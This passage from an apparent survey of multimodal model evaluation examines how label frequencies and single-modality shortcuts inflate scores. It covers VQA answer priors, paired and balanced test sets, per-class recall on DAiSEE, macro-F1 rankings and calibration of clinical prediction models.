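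The evidence for collapse comes from one dataset. On a second dataset, the spectrogram branch trained alone beat a conventional method by 0.048, just short of the 0.05 the protocol required to diagnose collapse. The same branch scored 0.72 alone and 0.56 inside the fused model, which suggests a similar problem that the fixed threshold excluded. On a third dataset, neither branch beat the conventional method by more than 0.01, so there was little for either to learn. The recordings in the main dataset came from six collections, and the collection alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.787. The absolute scores may therefore partly reflect models recognising the source, as in the ADHD study, although this affects comparisons between models on the same recordings less.

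### Training a model on one modality

Training a separate model on a single modality shows how well a model can do on a dataset without the others. Mullick, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *Text Takes Over* for MIntRec and MIntRec2.0, two datasets of video clips for recognising a speaker's intent, such as thanking, joking or taunting. MIntRec has 20 intents and MIntRec2.0 has 30, and each clip comes with text, video and audio.

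Mistral-7B, a language model that received only the text, beat all nine multimodal models in the study:

| Model | Inputs | MIntRec accuracy | MIntRec2.0 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | Text | 82.9% | 65.2% |
| SDIF, the best fusion model | Text, video, audio | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| BERT | Text | 70.8% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o | Text | 60.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o | Text and video frames | 59.5% | 41.8% |

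The ten-point gap between Mistral-7B and SDIF does not measure the value of text against that of fusion, because Mistral-7B is far larger. It was also fine-tuned on the task, whereas GPT-4o and the other multimodal language models had only a few examples in their prompts. When Mullick and colleagues gave a version of Mistral-7B the same kind of prompt without fine-tuning, it scored 64.3% and 39.8%, below SDIF on both datasets and below GPT-4o with video frames on the second.

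Fairer comparisons suggest a smaller benefit from video and audio. SDIF beat BERT, a text-only model much smaller than Mistral-7B, by only 2.0 and 1.5 points. Adding video frames to GPT-4o's input slightly lowered its accuracy on both datasets. On MIntRec, SDIF reached 72.8% with all three inputs and 69.9% with video and audio masked, a difference of 13 of the 445 test clips.

With only video, SDIF reached 17.8% accuracy, but its recall was zero for seven of the twelve intents that Mullick and colleagues list. It had partly collapsed onto a few labels, which overall accuracy does not show. With only audio, it reached 28.5%, and its results were more varied.

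They then removed the clips that at least two of three text-based models classified correctly, about 70% of MIntRec and over half of MIntRec2.0. On the remaining MIntRec clips, BERT's accuracy fell to 16.7% and SDIF's to 22.2%. The two models scored 67.6% and 59.4% on random subsets of the same size, so smaller training sets were not the main reason for the drop. However, BERT and a masked version of SDIF were used to select the clips for removal, so the low scores partly result from the selection. GPT-4o was not used in the selection, and adding video frames now raised its accuracy from 44.9% to 52.9%. This suggests that the frames help with clips whose text is ambiguous, though only 108 test clips were left.

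Asadi and colleagues obtained a more extreme result in medicine. They trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions it outperformed every multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since it had no images, it must have relied on patterns in the questions and answer options. Such results show that a shortcut exists in the data, but testing whether a particular multimodal model uses it requires changing that model's own inputs.

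### Text-only checks of benchmark questions

Prompting models can also show which individual questions need an image. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks by having five models from different companies each answer every question eight times without its image. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a diagram benchmark, and 51.2% on MMMU.

Yuan and colleagues removed questions that the models answered correctly more than 50% of the time, or more than 80% for yes-or-no questions, where guessing is right half the time. These cutoffs removed 9,465 questions, or 40.7%. They also removed faulty questions and those that nearly every model answered correctly with the image, leaving 7,262. Average scores fell by 20.3 points, but the ranking of 27 models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

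A model that answers correctly without an image may have guessed the most common answer or memorised the question from its training data, so a correct answer does not prove that the question can be solved from its text. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares four conditions: neither input, the image alone, the text alone, and both. Accuracy with neither input is the baseline. The gain from combining modalities is accuracy with both inputs minus the higher of the two single-input accuracies.

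They warn that these differences also depend on which models are tested. A question about a graph may need both the text and the graph, but models that read graphs badly will fail it in every condition, so combining the two will seem not to help. They therefore add an estimate based on the content of each question. For 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, they also check the results against human judgments of which inputs are sufficient.

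## Experiments that rebalance the data

Researchers can test for majority-class shortcuts by changing the dataset so that label frequencies no longer help a model, then measuring how far its scores fall. They have done this most thoroughly in visual question answering.

### When "yes" is usually right

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) released 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. Crowdworkers looked at the photographs and wrote questions meant to stump a "smart robot" but be easy for anyone who could see the picture. Ten other people then answered each question. A program's answer scores *n*/3, up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of those people who gave the same answer.

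Agrawal and colleagues reported several baselines alongside their best model:

| Method | All questions | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes", the most common answer | 29.7% | 70.8% |
| Most common answer for each type of question | 37.5% | 71.0% |
| Network with the image only | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| Network with the question only | 50.4% | 78.4% |
| Best model, with both | 57.8% | 80.5% |

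The best model scored 28 points higher than always answering "yes", but only 7 points higher than the same network without the image. On yes/no questions, removing the image lowered the score by only 2 points. About 59% of the yes/no answers were "yes", but always answering "yes" scores higher than 59% on these questions, largely because an answer needs only three of ten votes to earn full marks. People who saw only the question scored 40.8%, ten points below the question-only network. They could use common sense, but without a training set they couldn't know which answers were common in this dataset.

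The skew arose partly because the workers could see the picture when they wrote the questions, and people tend to ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" when there is one. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "yes" was right for 98% of the questions beginning "Is there a clock". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest or using the picture, scored 87%. The skew can also favor "no". In a similar dataset of clipart scenes, "no" scored 98% on questions beginning "Are there leaves on", because people asked about leaves when the trees had none.

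These are conditional priors, so making "yes" and "no" equally common overall would not remove them. Suppose a test has 100 questions about clocks, 98 of them with the answer "yes", and 100 about leaves, 98 of them with the answer "no". Half of the 200 answers are "yes", so the majority-class baseline is 50%, but a program that reads only the opening words still gets 196 right. Goyal and colleagues concluded that the answers have to be balanced for each question separately.

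### Two pictures for every question

In *Yin and Yang*, Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) had already rebalanced the clipart scenes this way. They gave workers a scene and a yes/no question and asked them to change the scene as little as possible so that the answer flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. The question then had two nearly identical scenes with opposite answers.

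They trained three models on the original data and again on the balanced data, and tested each version on both:

| Model | Original training, original test | Original training, balanced test | Balanced training, original test | Balanced training, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 78.9% | 66.0% | 60.8% | 63.3% |
| Question and whole scene | 78.5% | 65.9% | 69.2% | 71.0% |
| Question and relevant objects | 79.2% | 68.1% | 72.8% | 74.7% |

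Seeing the scene raised scores by at most 0.3 points with the original data for both training and testing, and by up to 11 points with balanced data for both. Always answering "no" still scored 63.9% on the balanced test, partly because the scoring rule gives credit for minority answers and partly because a fifth of the test items had no usable counterpart.

Goyal and colleagues could not ask workers to edit photographs to change the answer to a question, so they had them search for similar photographs instead. Each worker saw a question, a photograph and 24 similar photographs, and picked one of the 24 for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten more people then answered the question for the new photograph. The resulting dataset, VQA v2.0, has about 1.1 million question-image pairs.

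MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, was trained on the original data. Its accuracy fell from 60.36% on the original test to 54.22% on the balanced one, and from 81.20% to 70.40% on yes/no questions. The question-only network, which never saw a photograph, fell slightly more, from 48.21% to 41.40%, so MCB's lead over it hardly changed (12.2 points before, 12.8 after). The change in answer frequencies is therefore enough to explain MCB's drop, although the difficulty of telling two similar photographs apart might also have contributed.

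Training on balanced data widened that lead to 14.6 points with a training set of the original size, and to 16.1 with the full set. This suggests that the model made more use of the image.

Training on balanced data made another model, HieCoAtt, respond to the image more often, but hardly more accurately when it did. It gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of pairs after training on the original data and in 49.4% after training on balanced data. The share of pairs in which it got both right rose from 13.5% to 17.7%. But when it gave two different answers, both were right at most 34% of the time with the original data and at most 35% with the balanced data.

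### What balancing left behind

Workers found no suitable second photograph for 22% of the questions. Sometimes the object was so small that similar photographs didn't contain it. Sometimes the alternative was rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow, and the collection may have no photograph for which the answer to "Is the woman flying?" is "yes". For about another 9% of the questions, the second photograph had the same answer as the first. Always answering "yes" still scored 61.2% on the yes/no questions of the official v2.0 test.

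The answers to counting questions also stayed uneven. In *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2019) found that "2" was the answer to 31% of the "how many" questions in the original training data and 27% in v2.0. (Goyal and colleagues give 39% for the original dataset, so the two groups must have counted differently.) When models got such a question wrong, they mostly answered "2", "1" or "3", which are also the most common right answers.

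Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that models follow the frequencies. That may be true, but a model that does count will also confuse small numbers with each other, so a wrong "2" can be a counting error. Their proposed measure has a related weakness. For each answer, it multiplies the model's error rate when it gives that answer by σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* is the answer's share of the training data for that type of question. As *x* goes from 0 to 1, σ(*x*) rises only from 0.50 to 0.73, so the measure mostly reflects how often answers are wrong and only slightly how common they were in training.

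*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that more balancing is unlikely to remove all the shortcuts. When single words are balanced, combinations of words still predict the answer, so the combinations would have to be balanced too.

### Scoring both answers together

Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter score, which counts a pair as correct only if the model answers both scenes correctly. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, write it as

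pair accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ *C*ₐ*C*ᵦ,

where *N* is the number of pairs and each *C* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program that ignores the picture and always answers a given question the same way must give both members of a pair the same answer. The correct answers differ, so at least one *C* is 0 and so is the product. This holds for a constant "yes", for the usual answer to each type of question, and for a question-only network, however well it has learned the conditional priors.

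On the clipart pairs, the question-only model scored zero, as expected. The best model trained on the original data had 79.2% accuracy on the original test but got 9.8% of pairs right. Training on balanced data raised its pair score to 34.7% and the whole-scene model's from 3.2% to 23.1%.

Zero is the right baseline for pair accuracy only if a program always gives the same answer. A program that randomly outputs "yes" with probability *q* gets both scenes right with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which peaks at 25% when *q* = 0.5. Pair accuracy alone therefore can't show that the model with 23.1% did better than a coin flip.

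Counting the pairs with two wrong answers solves this. With two possible answers, let *r* be the share of pairs where the model gets both right, *w* the share where it gets both wrong, and *s* the share where it gives the same answer twice and so gets exactly one right. Ordinary accuracy is then *r* + *s*/2. Since the classes are balanced, Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus one, which equals *r* − *w* because *r* + *w* + *s* = 1.

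Imagine that actors record each transcript in our example twice, once calmly and once in distress. If models A, B and C keep their usual recalls and treat the two recordings independently, they score:

| Model | Both right | Both wrong | Same label twice | Both right minus both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always "calm") | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| B | 54% | 4% | 42% | 0.50 |
| C ("distressed" one time in ten) | 9% | 9% | 82% | 0 |
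| Fair coin | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |

Pairs of examples that share a transcript test whether a model uses something besides the transcript. They don't test whether it combines inputs, because a model could pass by using only the sound. Some datasets therefore vary more than one input. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) pairs hateful memes with harmless ones that differ only in the picture or only in the words. For example, "Love the way you smell today" is an insult over a picture of a skunk but not over one of roses. *NaturalBench* (2024) combines two images with two questions and includes a score that requires all four answers to be right. A model that ignores either the image or the question scores zero, while random guessing on two-option questions would score about 6%.

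Pair scores can fall while ordinary accuracy rises. Ye and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on geometry problems by rewarding correct answers. In two long runs, its accuracy on such problems rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%. They also tested it on pairs of plots that showed a named point in different places, asking it to find the point and read off a coordinate. Its pair accuracy on this task fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%.

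They then trained a larger model on paired plots with questions that required the image to answer. One question asked for the *x*-coordinate of the lowest point, which was −1 in one plot and 6 in the other. On new and more crowded plots, accuracy at finding the right point and reading it rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and to 87.5% after 100. Replacing the training images with grey rectangles removed essentially all of the gain at step 30, so the model had learned from the pictures.

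### Clips whose words mislead

*Words Speak Louder?* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to video clips of people speaking. A model classifies the speaker's sentiment as positive or negative. In 620 of the 900 clips, the words suggest the wrong sentiment, as when someone says sarcastically that "there's no place I would rather be". In the other 280, the words suggest the right sentiment but a facial expression or gesture is misleading.

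Wang and colleagues collected candidate clips from seven existing sources and showed the transcripts to four text-only language models. They kept a clip for the misleading-words group only if at least three models got it wrong, and for the misleading-face group only if at least three got it right. Three people then judged the transcript, the muted video and the full clip, in that order. The researchers kept a clip if most of these judges identified the label from the full clip and the opposite sentiment from the misleading part.

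| Method | Misleading words (620) | Misleading face (280) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "negative" | 61.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, transcript only | 5.5% | 99.3% |
| The same answers reversed | 94.4% | 0.7% |
| InternVL3-8B, muted video | 67.7% | 60.7% |
| InternVL3-8B, video and transcript | 21.6% | 98.9% |
| LLM-Fusion, all inputs | 58.8% | 93.1% |
| CoVeR, all inputs | 61.7% | 93.6% |

The reversed answers show that a test that removes one shortcut can create another. If the words always point to the wrong answer, a program can score 94.4% by reading them and giving the opposite answer, without using any sound or picture. This method is almost always wrong on the other group, so Wang and colleagues want readers to look at both scores.

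Even together, the two scores don't rule out that a model relies on the majority label, because "negative" is the more common label in both groups. Always answering "negative" is right on 68.7% of the 900 clips. LLM-Fusion, a model trained on data from the same sources, gets 69.5%, and Wang and colleagues' improved version, CoVeR, gets 71.6%. In one source, all 53 clips are negative. It would also help to report recall for positive and negative clips, since the two groups balance the relation between words and label but not the labels themselves.

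Their comparison of the same model with and without the transcript is stronger evidence. Adding the transcript to the muted video lowered the accuracy of three vision-language models by 46 to 53 points on the clips with misleading words. The accuracy of a model that always gave the same answer would not have changed. The size of the drop is partly due to selection, because the words in these clips had already misled most of a panel of language models, so it is little evidence of how often ordinary speech would mislead a model. The models tested without training on these sources were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

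### Questions with the answer in one place

In *Moground*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked every question individually. Their dataset, MoGround, pairs images with captions. A large language model writes a four-option question whose answer should be in only one of the two. A model then answers the question with the image alone, with the caption alone and with both. They keep a question about the image only if the model is right with the image alone and with both, but wrong with the caption alone. This filter removed 74.5% of the candidate questions.

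Two people checked 250 of the remaining questions and agreed in at least 96.8% of cases that only one input held the answer. As a further check, seven open models tried to answer the image questions from the caption alone. They did no better than chance on the questions that passed the filter, but scored 12.7% above chance on those that failed it.

MoGround measures distraction, Zhou and colleagues' term for how often a model that answers correctly from the image alone answers wrongly when the irrelevant caption is added. The rate ranged from 3.4% to 13.6% across the seven models. On a harder set, with captions that a person wrote to steer models towards a wrong option, the rate averaged 27.4% for the same models, compared with 9.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

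A prior-only classifier that always picks option A never changes its answer, so it gets a perfect distraction rate of zero, although its accuracy is only about 25%. A random guesser has a distraction rate of 75%. The rate is informative only alongside the accuracy with the image alone, which Zhou and colleagues also report.

Their results also suggest that text does not always dominate. On a third set, with harder reading questions, irrelevant images distracted four of the seven models more than irrelevant text did, while irrelevant text was more distracting for two. Models were generally more easily distracted from the kind of input they were worse at using. These experiments don't test whether a model can combine inputs, because each answer is found in only one of them.

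### Is a balanced test realistic?

None of these datasets keeps the class mix found in real use, and some researchers think that makes the scores misleading. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026), a paper on software for detecting internal ocean waves in satellite images, calls balanced-test accuracy "the wrong number to trust" when most images in actual use belong to one class.

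A balanced test helps to show whether a model's outputs depend on its inputs, while a test with the natural class mix estimates how often those outputs will be right. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) uses both tests to evaluate software that detects attacks on networked devices, with the natural test as the main one. In the natural test set, 94.7% of the observations are attacks, so a program that always raised an alarm would be 94.7% accurate there and 50% accurate on the balanced set. The models and thresholds are the same in both tests, so any change in accuracy comes from the class mix.

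If a balanced test set and a natural one differ only in their class mix, results from the balanced set can also be used to estimate accuracy on the natural one, by weighting each class's recall by its natural share. *PaperScorer* (2026) checked this with four models that predict whether a paper was accepted. The estimates differed from the measured accuracies by 0.3 to 3.1 points.

That conversion assumes that the items within each class stay the same. Paired datasets deliberately break this assumption by adding near misses, which can be harder or easier than the cases a model handles in use. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (Beňová, Gregor and Šimko, 2026) compared the wrong images and captions that the makers of two benchmarks had chosen with wrong ones that models had retrieved in a search. On one benchmark, models preferred the correct item 85% of the time against the makers'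 choices but only 77% against the retrieved ones. On the other, the makers' choices were harder.

The clipart experiment also partly supports the objection. Balanced training lowered the best model's accuracy on the original test from 79.2% to 72.8%, so the biased model would have been more accurate for anyone whose questions followed the original frequencies. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* defends some of these habits as useful knowledge, such as guessing that a person receiving a gift is happy when the picture is unclear.

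But the original answer frequencies probably didn't match those in real use, and an unbalanced test is realistic only if its imbalance comes from the same source as the imbalance in use. Agrawal and colleagues hoped that visual question answering would help people with impaired vision, who can't check for a clock tower before asking whether there is one. For them, "yes" would presumably be right much less often than for crowdworkers who could see the photograph.

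Even a test set built to match the expected class mix can overestimate a model's precision. In the ocean-wave project, the researchers expected a precision of 0.927 based on such a set, but the model's precision in actual use was 0.794. They recommend reporting results side by side from a balanced test, a test with the expected class mix, and the model's use in the field.

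## Audits of classifiers trained on imbalanced multimodal data

Researchers usually train classifiers on data with the natural class mix, so a model can learn the class prior. Per-class recall shows how heavily the model relies on that prior. In September 2026, Li published per-class recall for eleven methods on DAiSEE, the classroom dataset. Because DAiSEE has only one modality, the results can show reliance on label frequencies but can't be used to assess fusion.

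Annotators rated each clip's engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration on a four-level scale. In the table below, confusion and frustration are "absent" at the lowest level and "present" at the other three. Accuracy and macro-F1 are averages over the four states, except that the macro-F1 for Li's own method covers only confusion and frustration. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Recall, confusion absent | Recall, confusion present | Recall, frustration absent | Recall, frustration present |
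|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoSwinEmotion | 56.68 | 43.92 | 94.5 | 10.9 | 94.4 | 14.8 |
| SE-ResNet50+LSTM | 53.72 | 45.58 | 65.6 | 43.9 | 83.6 | 24.8 |
| OptShuffleNetV2 | 49.39 | 42.26 | 68.9 | 37.4 | 72.3 | 36.8 |
| ResNet18+TCN | 48.86 | 44.17 | 58.1 | 53.9 | 67.5 | 52.1 |
| Li's method (AHLS) | 48.15 | 47.70 | 52.8 | 42.9 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 47.53 | 37.07 | 62.5 | 39.4 | 74.4 | 27.6 |
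| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 46.90 | 34.69 | 66.6 | 31.2 | 78.0 | 22.0 |
| EfficientNetB7+LSTM | 46.08 | 39.26 | 67.6 | 42.5 | 75.4 | 27.0 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 41.74 | 34.60 | 46.7 | 54.3 | 44.0 | 62.4 |
| Support vector machine | 41.18 | 33.83 | 44.6 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 50.7 |
| Logistic regression | 38.86 | 32.93 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 41.4 | 62.4 |

VideoSwinEmotion, the most accurate method, recognises about 94% of the clips without confusion or frustration but misses most of the others. Li reports an accuracy of 68.86% on confusion. The method's recalls for clips with and without confusion imply that about 69.3% of the test clips show no confusion, so always answering "absent" would have been slightly more accurate.

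VideoSwinEmotion's high recall on the majority classes accounts for its entire lead. At that class mix, it is about 10 points more accurate on confusion than the runner-up, SE-ResNet50+LSTM. On frustration it is about 6 points more accurate, if the test set has the same class mix as the whole dataset. These two gains alone would give it a 4-point lead when averaged over the four ratings, but its overall lead is only 3 points, so it must be slightly less accurate than the runner-up on engagement and boredom combined.

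The classifier seldom outputs the rare labels, but its predictions carry a little information about the clips. Its two recalls add up to 105% for confusion and 109% for frustration, compared with 100% for a prior-only classifier.

Li built VideoSwinEmotion into a live classroom system because of its mean accuracy, before analysing recall by class. In a trial with ten students, an experienced instructor could interpret the system's record of engagement and boredom, but confusion and frustration appeared less often. Li now calls mean accuracy misleading on this dataset.

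### Reweighting when the evidence is weak

The five conventional methods in the table, including k-nearest neighbours and logistic regression, all used class weights or a similar correction. Logistic regression has the highest recall for confusion and ties for the highest recall for frustration. But it wrongly flags about 60% of the clips that show neither, and its macro-F1 of 32.93% is the lowest of all. Li describes this as over-correction.

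Logistic regression may have a more basic problem, which is that it learned nothing about either state. Its recalls sum to 100.3% for confusion and 103.8% for frustration. With 1,638 test clips, a classifier that guessed at random, using each label as often as this model did, could get a sum five or six points from 100% by chance. Class weights cannot make up for missing evidence, and the model's only inputs were 40 numbers per clip, four facial-expression scores for each of ten frames.

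Its macro-F1 is also low compared with guessing. Guessing classes in their true proportions gives an expected macro-F1 of 50% with two classes and 25% with four, which averages 37.5% across two two-class ratings and two four-class ratings. All five conventional methods score below 37.5%.

ResNet18+TCN is a better example of balanced performance. It detects more than half of the clips with confusion and of those with frustration, and it correctly recognises 58% of the clips without confusion and 68% of those without frustration. Its two recalls add up to 112% for confusion and 120% for frustration, the highest sums in the table, although it ranks only fourth in accuracy.

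Large class weights can also make training unstable. In Li's preliminary runs, this happened consistently when the largest weight was more than about ten times the smallest. Weighting all four levels of frustration by their frequency would require a ratio of 79, because 6,887 clips have the lowest level and 87 have the highest. Li therefore merged the upper three levels, which cut the ratio to 3.4.

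### When another metric changes the ranking

VideoSwinEmotion has the highest accuracy in the DAiSEE table, but its macro-F1 is lower than that of SE-ResNet50+LSTM and ResNet18+TCN. Li's own method has an average macro-F1 of 39.58% over all four ratings, with 29.28% on engagement, 33.64% on boredom, 46.85% on confusion and 48.54% on frustration. The 47.70% that makes it appear to lead on macro-F1 is the average of only the confusion and frustration scores.

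Two-class ratings tend to have higher macro-F1 scores than four-class ones, so leaving out engagement and boredom inflates the result. Li's method ranks fifth if we average all four ratings for every method, and eighth if we average only confusion and frustration. Its recalls for those two add up to slightly less than 100%. These results undermine Li's suggestion that the choice of labels may matter more than the size of the network. Li presents the link only as an association, based on one training run per method, and did not test different labelling schemes on the same network.

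A study with two modalities shows a similar dependence on the metric. Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026), in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, compared ways of stopping one modality from dominating training. Their method, PGGB, regularly tests how well each modality's features predict the label on their own, then enlarges the training updates for the weaker modality. One of their datasets, Twitter15, contains tweets with images, labelled positive, neutral or negative. These are the results over five training runs, with standard deviations:

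| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PGGB | 66.85 ± 0.50 | 54.20 ± 4.32 |
| MMPareto | 66.81 ± 0.47 | 55.36 ± 2.65 |
| AGM | 66.79 ± 0.47 | 54.15 ± 2.01 |
| G-Blend | 66.66 ± 0.57 | 56.29 ± 1.56 |
| No balancing | 66.60 ± 0.57 | 51.33 ± 4.18 |
| PGGB with OGM-GE | 66.59 ± 0.51 | 52.72 ± 3.38 |
| OGM-GE | 66.33 ± 0.21 | 49.98 ± 5.12 |
| CGGM | 62.41 ± 0.36 | 39.02 ± 0.28 |

The first seven methods are within 0.6 points of each other on accuracy but span more than six points on macro-F1. When the methods are ranked by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, PGGB drops from first to third and G-Blend rises from fourth to first. Vo and colleagues attribute the gap between the two metrics to the unequal sizes of the three classes. On CREMA-D, a set of clips of acted emotions, the two metrics differ by less than 0.6 points for every method that has both scores.

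Macro-F1 can change while accuracy does not. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tweets are negative and a model never predicts "negative". If it then changes 60 of its predictions to "negative", correcting 30 mistakes and making 30 new ones, accuracy stays the same, but F1 for the negative class rises from 0 to 0.375. This adds 12.5 points to macro-F1, apart from the effect of small changes in F1 for the other two classes.

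Without balancing, macro-F1 has a standard deviation of 4.18 points between runs of the same method, compared with 0.57 for accuracy. Some runs probably neglect a small class more than others, though only per-class recalls could confirm this. CGGM's macro-F1 is less than six points above the 33.3% that a prior-only classifier can reach with three classes. Vo and colleagues attribute its poor results to the network they used, which differs from the one CGGM was designed for.

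On both metrics, the differences between the leading methods are mostly no larger than the variation between runs, so their exact order means little. Vo and colleagues also found that Adam, the training algorithm they used for Twitter15, cancels much of PGGB's effect. On another dataset, Adam reduced an intended 48% increase in one modality's updates to 17%.

Two choices in the study could hide poor performance on rare classes. For each run, Vo and colleagues calculated macro-F1 at the epoch with the best test accuracy. Another epoch might have had a higher macro-F1, and choosing the epoch this way also inflates the accuracies somewhat. They also compared modalities by the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on each one's features. If one label dominates, a classifier that learns nothing from its modality can still reach the majority-class baseline, so this comparison may understate the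 gap between modalities.

### Probabilities for rare conditions

Predicted probabilities should also be compared with the class prior. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that use health records over time and a chest X-ray to predict which of 25 conditions intensive-care patients have. Each condition affects between 6% and 45% of the training patients. MedFuse, the main model, combines both inputs and has an average AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.681 for a records-only model and 0.654 for an X-ray-only model.

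For one condition, the Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities, here multiplied by 100) is 7.99. That looks close to the ideal score of zero. But it is 76.07 for patients who have the condition and 1.02 for those who do not. The overall score is the average of these two, weighted by the share *π* of patients with the condition:

7.99 = 76.07*π* + 1.02(1 − *π*),

so *π* is about 9.3%. We can then work out the scores of a forecast that gives every patient a 9.3% probability:

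| Forecast | All patients | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 7.99 | 76.07 | 1.02 |
| 9.3% for everyone | 8.4 | 82.3 | 0.9 |

This comparison is inferred from the three published scores; Lechuga López and colleagues do not report it. It implies that the model's error is only about 5% lower than the prior-only forecast's. A score of 76 for patients with the condition corresponds to a typical predicted probability of about 13%, only slightly above the 9.3% that the prior-only forecast gives every patient.

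Lechuga López and colleagues focus on calibration, or whether stated probabilities match actual frequencies. They measure it with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by the model's confidence in its label and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of correct labels. For MedFuse, the error averages only 2.1 percentage points across the 25 conditions. Calculated separately for patients with and without a condition, it is 49.2 and 8.9 points respectively. They conclude that the overall figure conceals severe miscalibration.

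A prior-only forecast casts doubt on that conclusion. About 8.6% of the training patients had an acute myocardial infarction (a heart attack). If the same share applies in the test set, a forecast of 8.6% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, yet its errors by class are almost the same as MedFuse's:

| Forecast for heart attack | All patients | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFuse | 0.8 | 86.9 | 8.1 |
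| 8.6% for everyone | 0 | 91.4 | 8.6 |

The constant forecast predicts "no heart attack" with 91.4% confidence for every patient, so it is always wrong for patients who had one, and its error for them is 91.4 points. A large error for the rare class may therefore mean only that the condition is rare and the evidence for it is weak. The evidence does help MedFuse identify heart attacks to some extent, since its AUROC is 0.713.

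The same doubt affects the main finding of Lechuga López and colleagues, which concerns selective prediction, where the model passes its most uncertain cases to a doctor and is scored on the rest. They found that this often made the scores worse, especially for conditions with large positive-class errors. For acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes strokes, MedFuse has an AUROC of 0.856 and an AUPRC of 0.432 on all patients. The scores for the remaining patients average 0.560 and 0.075 over a range of uncertainty cut-offs.

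They attribute such failures to miscalibration, but the class prior could also explain them. Uncertainty is greatest at a predicted probability of 50%. Only 8% of patients have the disease, so few predictions are likely to exceed 50%, and the most uncertain predictions are mostly those with the highest probabilities. Referring these patients to a doctor removes the clearest cases of the disease first and leaves a group with few cases, which by itself lowers AUPRC. This could be a sensible use of a doctor's time, but it would still miss patients who have the disease and received a very low predicted probability.

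Their experiment with class weights fits this explanation. With extra weight on the rare positives, MedFuse's scores for cerebrovascular disease on all patients hardly changed (an AUROC of 0.871 and an AUPRC of 0.431), while its selective AUROC and AUPRC rose to 0.872 and 0.491. The model ranked patients about as well as before, but the weights raised its predicted probabilities, so the 50% threshold no longer selected only the most likely cases.

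The weights made the probabilities less accurate. For heart attacks, the overall calibration error rose from 0.8 to 9.6 points, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.713 to 0.716. Across all 25 conditions, the average error rose from 2.1 to 4.9 points and AUROC from 0.739 to 0.742. But the average error for patients with a condition fell from 49.2 to 8.4 points, and someone who looked only at this figure would conclude that the weights had largely fixed the model's calibration.

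### A benchmark without collapse

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* compares nine methods on HAC, a dataset in which humans, animals and cartoon characters perform seven actions. The models learned from video and sound of two kinds of performer and were tested on the third. None of the methods collapsed, and each recognised at least some clips of every action.

That is reassuring, but the test is not demanding. The classes seem to be nearly equal in size, at least in the human clips, where the simplest method's average recall (75.93%) almost equals its accuracy (75.91%). Favouring one label would do little to raise a model's accuracy there. The criterion is also lenient, since a classifier that guesses at random would normally pass it.

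The classifiers also had trouble recognising "drinking" in animals and cartoons. Recall ranged from 9.0% to 15.8% for animals and from 3.2% to 25.4% for cartoons, compared with 43.4% to 58.1% for humans. Guessing evenly among seven actions would give 14.3%. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* suggests that drinking looks and sounds like eating and varies a lot between styles.

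Overall accuracy does not show how well a classifier recognises each class. MOOSA was the second most accurate method on the cartoon clips, at 54.8%, but recognised only 3.2% of the drinking clips. RNA-Net, with an accuracy of 53.6%, recognised 25.4% of them and had a slightly higher average recall.

The recalls also don't show which modality the models used. In a separate test on HAC, removing the sound lowered average accuracy by at most 3.2 points, while removing the video lowered it by 36.5 to 43.9 points. To check whether a weak sound network explained the small drop from removing sound, the researchers trained a stronger one on sound alone. It reached only 28.5%, compared with 66.8% for video alone, so the sound itself probably contains much less information about the action.

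### Why a model misses a rare class

Low recall for a rare class can have several causes, and recall values alone cannot distinguish them. The model may predict the majority label despite useful evidence for the rare class, because the prior favours the majority. The inputs may also contain little evidence, or there may be too few examples to learn from.

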